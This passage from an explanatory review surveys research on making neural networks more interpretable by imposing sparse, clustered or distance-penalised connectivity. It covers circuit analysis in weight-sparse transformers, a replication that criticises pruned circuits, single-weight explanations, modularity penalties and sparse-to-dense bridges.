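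This design imposes sparsity but no block structure, and the circuits are not isolated. The two neurons and the attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough for someone to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The many connections outside each circuit could let the rest of the network influence it, though these counts do not measure how strongly.

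### A prediction that held outside the circuit

The bracket circuit is the best evidence that sparsity improved understanding. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens (pieces of text) gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a simple one. If a comment before a simple list adds an unmatched bracket, making two in 12 tokens, the average rises to 0.17, and the model should mistake the list for a nested one.

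Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and both occurred. The long lists caused errors in the complete network as well as the circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. By studying a small part of the network, they had correctly predicted how the whole would behave on new inputs, as the narrower version of Simon's claim requires.

However, this is one circuit, and the researchers chose their three detailed examples because they seemed simple. Each took about a day's work. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

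### Whether pruning finds the network's own circuits

In a 2026 replication, a researcher trained similar models on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same level of performance, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The replication nevertheless argues that the pruning method can find circuits that the full network does not use, for four reasons:

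- **Nonsense tasks.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the full network, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words.
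- **Changed meanings.** One node responded positively to male names in the full network but negatively to female names in the circuit.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

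The rescaling of the residual stream before the final prediction explains part of this. Suppose the signal for the right answer is 1 in a stream of length 10, so that rescaling reduces it to 0.1. If pruning halves the signal to 0.5 but shrinks the stream to length 2, the rescaled signal rises to 0.25, and the circuit seems to do the job better. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full network, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale did not reliably improve generalisation, which got better in one model and worse in another.

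A commenter who had seen similar results with parameter decomposition accepted the criticism and recommended testing circuits with random or deliberately damaging ablations, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

The replication is strong evidence that a small circuit with good performance can be misleading. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits, because the researcher mostly set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits also fail a stricter test, in which discarded nodes may take any value they have on ordinary text. The successful predictions about brackets are therefore better evidence for their account of that circuit than its small size is.

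### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the pruning problem is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the network intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* for samples of nonzero feedforward weights in two sparse and two dense models. They found the places in a text where removing a weight changed the predictions most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule is that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

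To test a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 1, that recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 8, that recovers 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, above their pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because a rule that broad would explain little about the weight.

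| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Python model from OpenAI, sparse** | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| **Stories model, sparse** | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| **Stories model, dense** | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| **Pythia-70m, dense** | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for one text as 17 to 35 per cent in sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent in dense ones. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the gap. The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The ratio between their figures rises from about 2 to more than 6.

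This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most depend only on the current token or its neighbours. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

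Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed weights one at a time, so their results do not show whether the explanations of individual weights can be combined. The comparison between sparse and dense models also partly reflects how computation is distributed across the weights. In a sparse model, more single weights have a noticeable effect, while a dense model may spread the same computation over many weights that are hard to describe individually.

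### Forcing connections into blocks

Filan and colleagues used a penalty and specially chosen starting weights to train networks to be more clustered, with little loss of accuracy. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler penalty to a wider range of models and asked whether the resulting modules were easier to understand.

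They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into *k* groups and measure clusterability as

*C* = Σ(squared weights inside groups) / Σ(all squared weights)

A *C* of 1 means that no weight connects different groups, while a random matrix split into *k* equal groups gives about 1/*k*. Training rewards a high *C* as well as accurate predictions. The experiments mostly used four groups and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, since training can arrange the weights to fit any grouping.

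Ordinary training produced almost no modular structure. When a layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was divided into two groups, the best division had a clusterability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. With four groups, the language model Pythia-70m scored 0.24, slightly below chance. Two rounds of further training with the penalty raised its score to 0.97.

A network that scores 0.97 may not be nearly decomposable, because squaring the weights can make small ones look less important than they are. If all weights inside the groups have one size and all weights between them have another, this score means that the weights between groups are about a ninth as large as those inside. There are three times as many of them, so they still make up about a quarter of the total link strength. Their combined influence could be considerable, as with the many weak links in Simon's building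 with 1,000 rooms.

The benefits for understanding were limited. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, Golechha and colleagues pruned away connections to find a circuit for each class. The ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those of the modular one. By their count, connections between groups made up only 0.4 per cent of the network, so removing them cannot by itself explain the difference. But smaller circuits are only indirect evidence that a network is easier to understand, and the replication of the OpenAI work gives a reason to be careful with circuits found by pruning.

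Training for modularity did not make the modules more specialised. Groups specialised in classes in both the modular and the ordinary image classifier, though in the modular one a single group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. For about 80 per cent of the examples given to GPT-2, no module was sufficient by itself. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of another comparison of GPT-2's modules, so it doesn't show whether they specialised.

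Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suspect their groups are at the wrong level of detail. Another likely reason is that they penalised only the matrices into and out of the feedforward blocks in the language models. The attention layers could still mix information from different groups, so a group that was nearly isolated inside one block may not have been isolated in the whole model.

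Performance held up better in a simpler network, a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. Every component was completely clustered, yet the network appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary one. Imposing modularity therefore need not reduce accuracy on a simple task, but the resulting algorithm may be no different and no easier to understand.

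### Charging for long connections

Penalizing long connections more than short ones encourages both sparsity and block structure. Liu, Gan and Tegmark did this in *Seeing is Believing* by giving each neuron a position in space. On many simple tasks, they could then see modules in a drawing of the network.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) extended this to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful actions. The programs moved around small grids, either to reach one of two keys or to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The obstacle task had two- and three-dimensional versions. Each network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

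The penalty grows with the logarithm of a weight's size, so it is smaller for one strong connection than for several weak ones with the same total. Ignoring distance, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, for a weight of 1, and 0.81 for two weights of 0.5 together. Ordinary weight decay penalises the single large weight more. The training procedure also swaps the positions of neurons when this lowers the penalty, which can bring neurons that work together closer to each other. Leaving out either the distance penalty or the swaps made the networks less modular.

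The networks developed a separate module for each direction of movement. Soligo and colleagues tested these modules by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one network trained on the three-dimensional task, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In one trained on the key task, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. In a less strongly penalised network, the reductions were 91 per cent for one direction and 42 per cent for the other.

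In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered overall success but did not raise the proportion of moves that ended in failure. The remaining modules could still make sensible decisions, which is close to Simon's short-run independence. In the key task, both modules always needed the identity of the target key as input. This shared input resembles the corridor connecting the rooms in Simon's building, but it is simple enough for an investigator to follow.

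This is the clearest evidence that imposed modules can be studied separately, though the tasks make separation easy. Each direction has its own coordinates and moves, just as the two sums in the experiment by Csordás and colleagues had their own inputs and outputs. The interventions also disabled one module at a time, so they do not measure how the effects of removing two together would interact.

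At the point where modules appeared, the penalty had reduced success rates by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training also took 17 per cent longer. However, the penalty cut the number of parameters by about 90 per cent or more, so the networks need less computation to run. As the penalty increased in the obstacle tasks, the networks gave more weight to the goal and less to the obstacles. They may therefore have become easier to understand partly because they were doing a simpler task.

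Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play the video game Pong. Although it formed only one module, the researchers could see from its sparse connections that it relied on its opponent's position. This worked because the opponent always followed the ball, but the network could fail against an opponent with a different strategy. When the researchers retrained networks without this information, performance fell only slightly.

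### What the imposed structure costs

The three main designs impose different structures, so their costs and benefits are not directly comparable:

| | Few connections | Connections in blocks | Short connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Gao and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues |
| **Sparsity** | Strong | Not required inside blocks | Strong |
| **Block structure** | Not imposed | Imposed within single matrices | Encouraged across layers |
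| **Scale** | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Language models with up to about a billion parameters | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons |
| **Cost** | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model | Little loss on several tasks, but worse results on Gemma | 0.8 to 12.5% lower success rates and 17% more training time |
| **Evidence of better understanding** | Much smaller circuits and correct predictions of new errors | Smaller circuits in image classifiers, but no added specialisation | Disabling a module mostly stops moves in one direction |

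The method with the best evidence on language models also takes by far the most compute. Computer chips are efficient when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

OpenAI's researchers found that enlarging a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. Their *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that bigger and sparser models were increasingly capable and had increasingly simple circuits. But the researchers have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Even in their existing models, more complex tasks still involve nodes that serve several purposes.

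Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on leogao's 2025 announcement of the work that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The experiments so far do not show how much sparsity would help with such a circuit.

### From modular networks to ordinary ones

A sparse network that closes strings correctly proves that a simple mechanism can do the task, but not that dense networks use the same mechanism. Similar performance is weak evidence that two networks work the same way, because Clune and colleagues found networks that performed perfectly with and without clear modules, and Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed the same function.

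Similar mistakes are somewhat better evidence. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models had difficulty with largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points. The tendency to misjudge long nested lists is more specific evidence, because the researchers had predicted it from how the sparse circuit averages its signal. Dense models might average in a similar way, although long lists could also lead to errors for another reason.

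To connect the two kinds of model directly, they trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model. At each stage, a *bridge* translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. Training encourages the output to match the dense model's original prediction when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They worked out how the sparse model's quotation channel would change if the mark were single, translated that change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, changing a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but by less.

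These tests show that the sparse model can help researchers find changes that control a dense model in predictable ways, but not that the dense model's own parts interact weakly. A translated change may affect many of the dense model's neurons at once, and the two models could use different steps between the same intermediate results. The training also covers only computations that switch models once. Four layers with two blocks each allow 256 combinations of sparse and dense blocks, and those with several switches might reveal differences that a single switch does not.

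Gao and colleagues regard the bridge results as preliminary. Because a complete sparse counterpart of a leading model would take too much compute, they suggest building one for a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This sparse counterpart could miss interactions that occur only outside that range, so a researcher who wanted to rule out deception in general would still have to look for them in the dense model.
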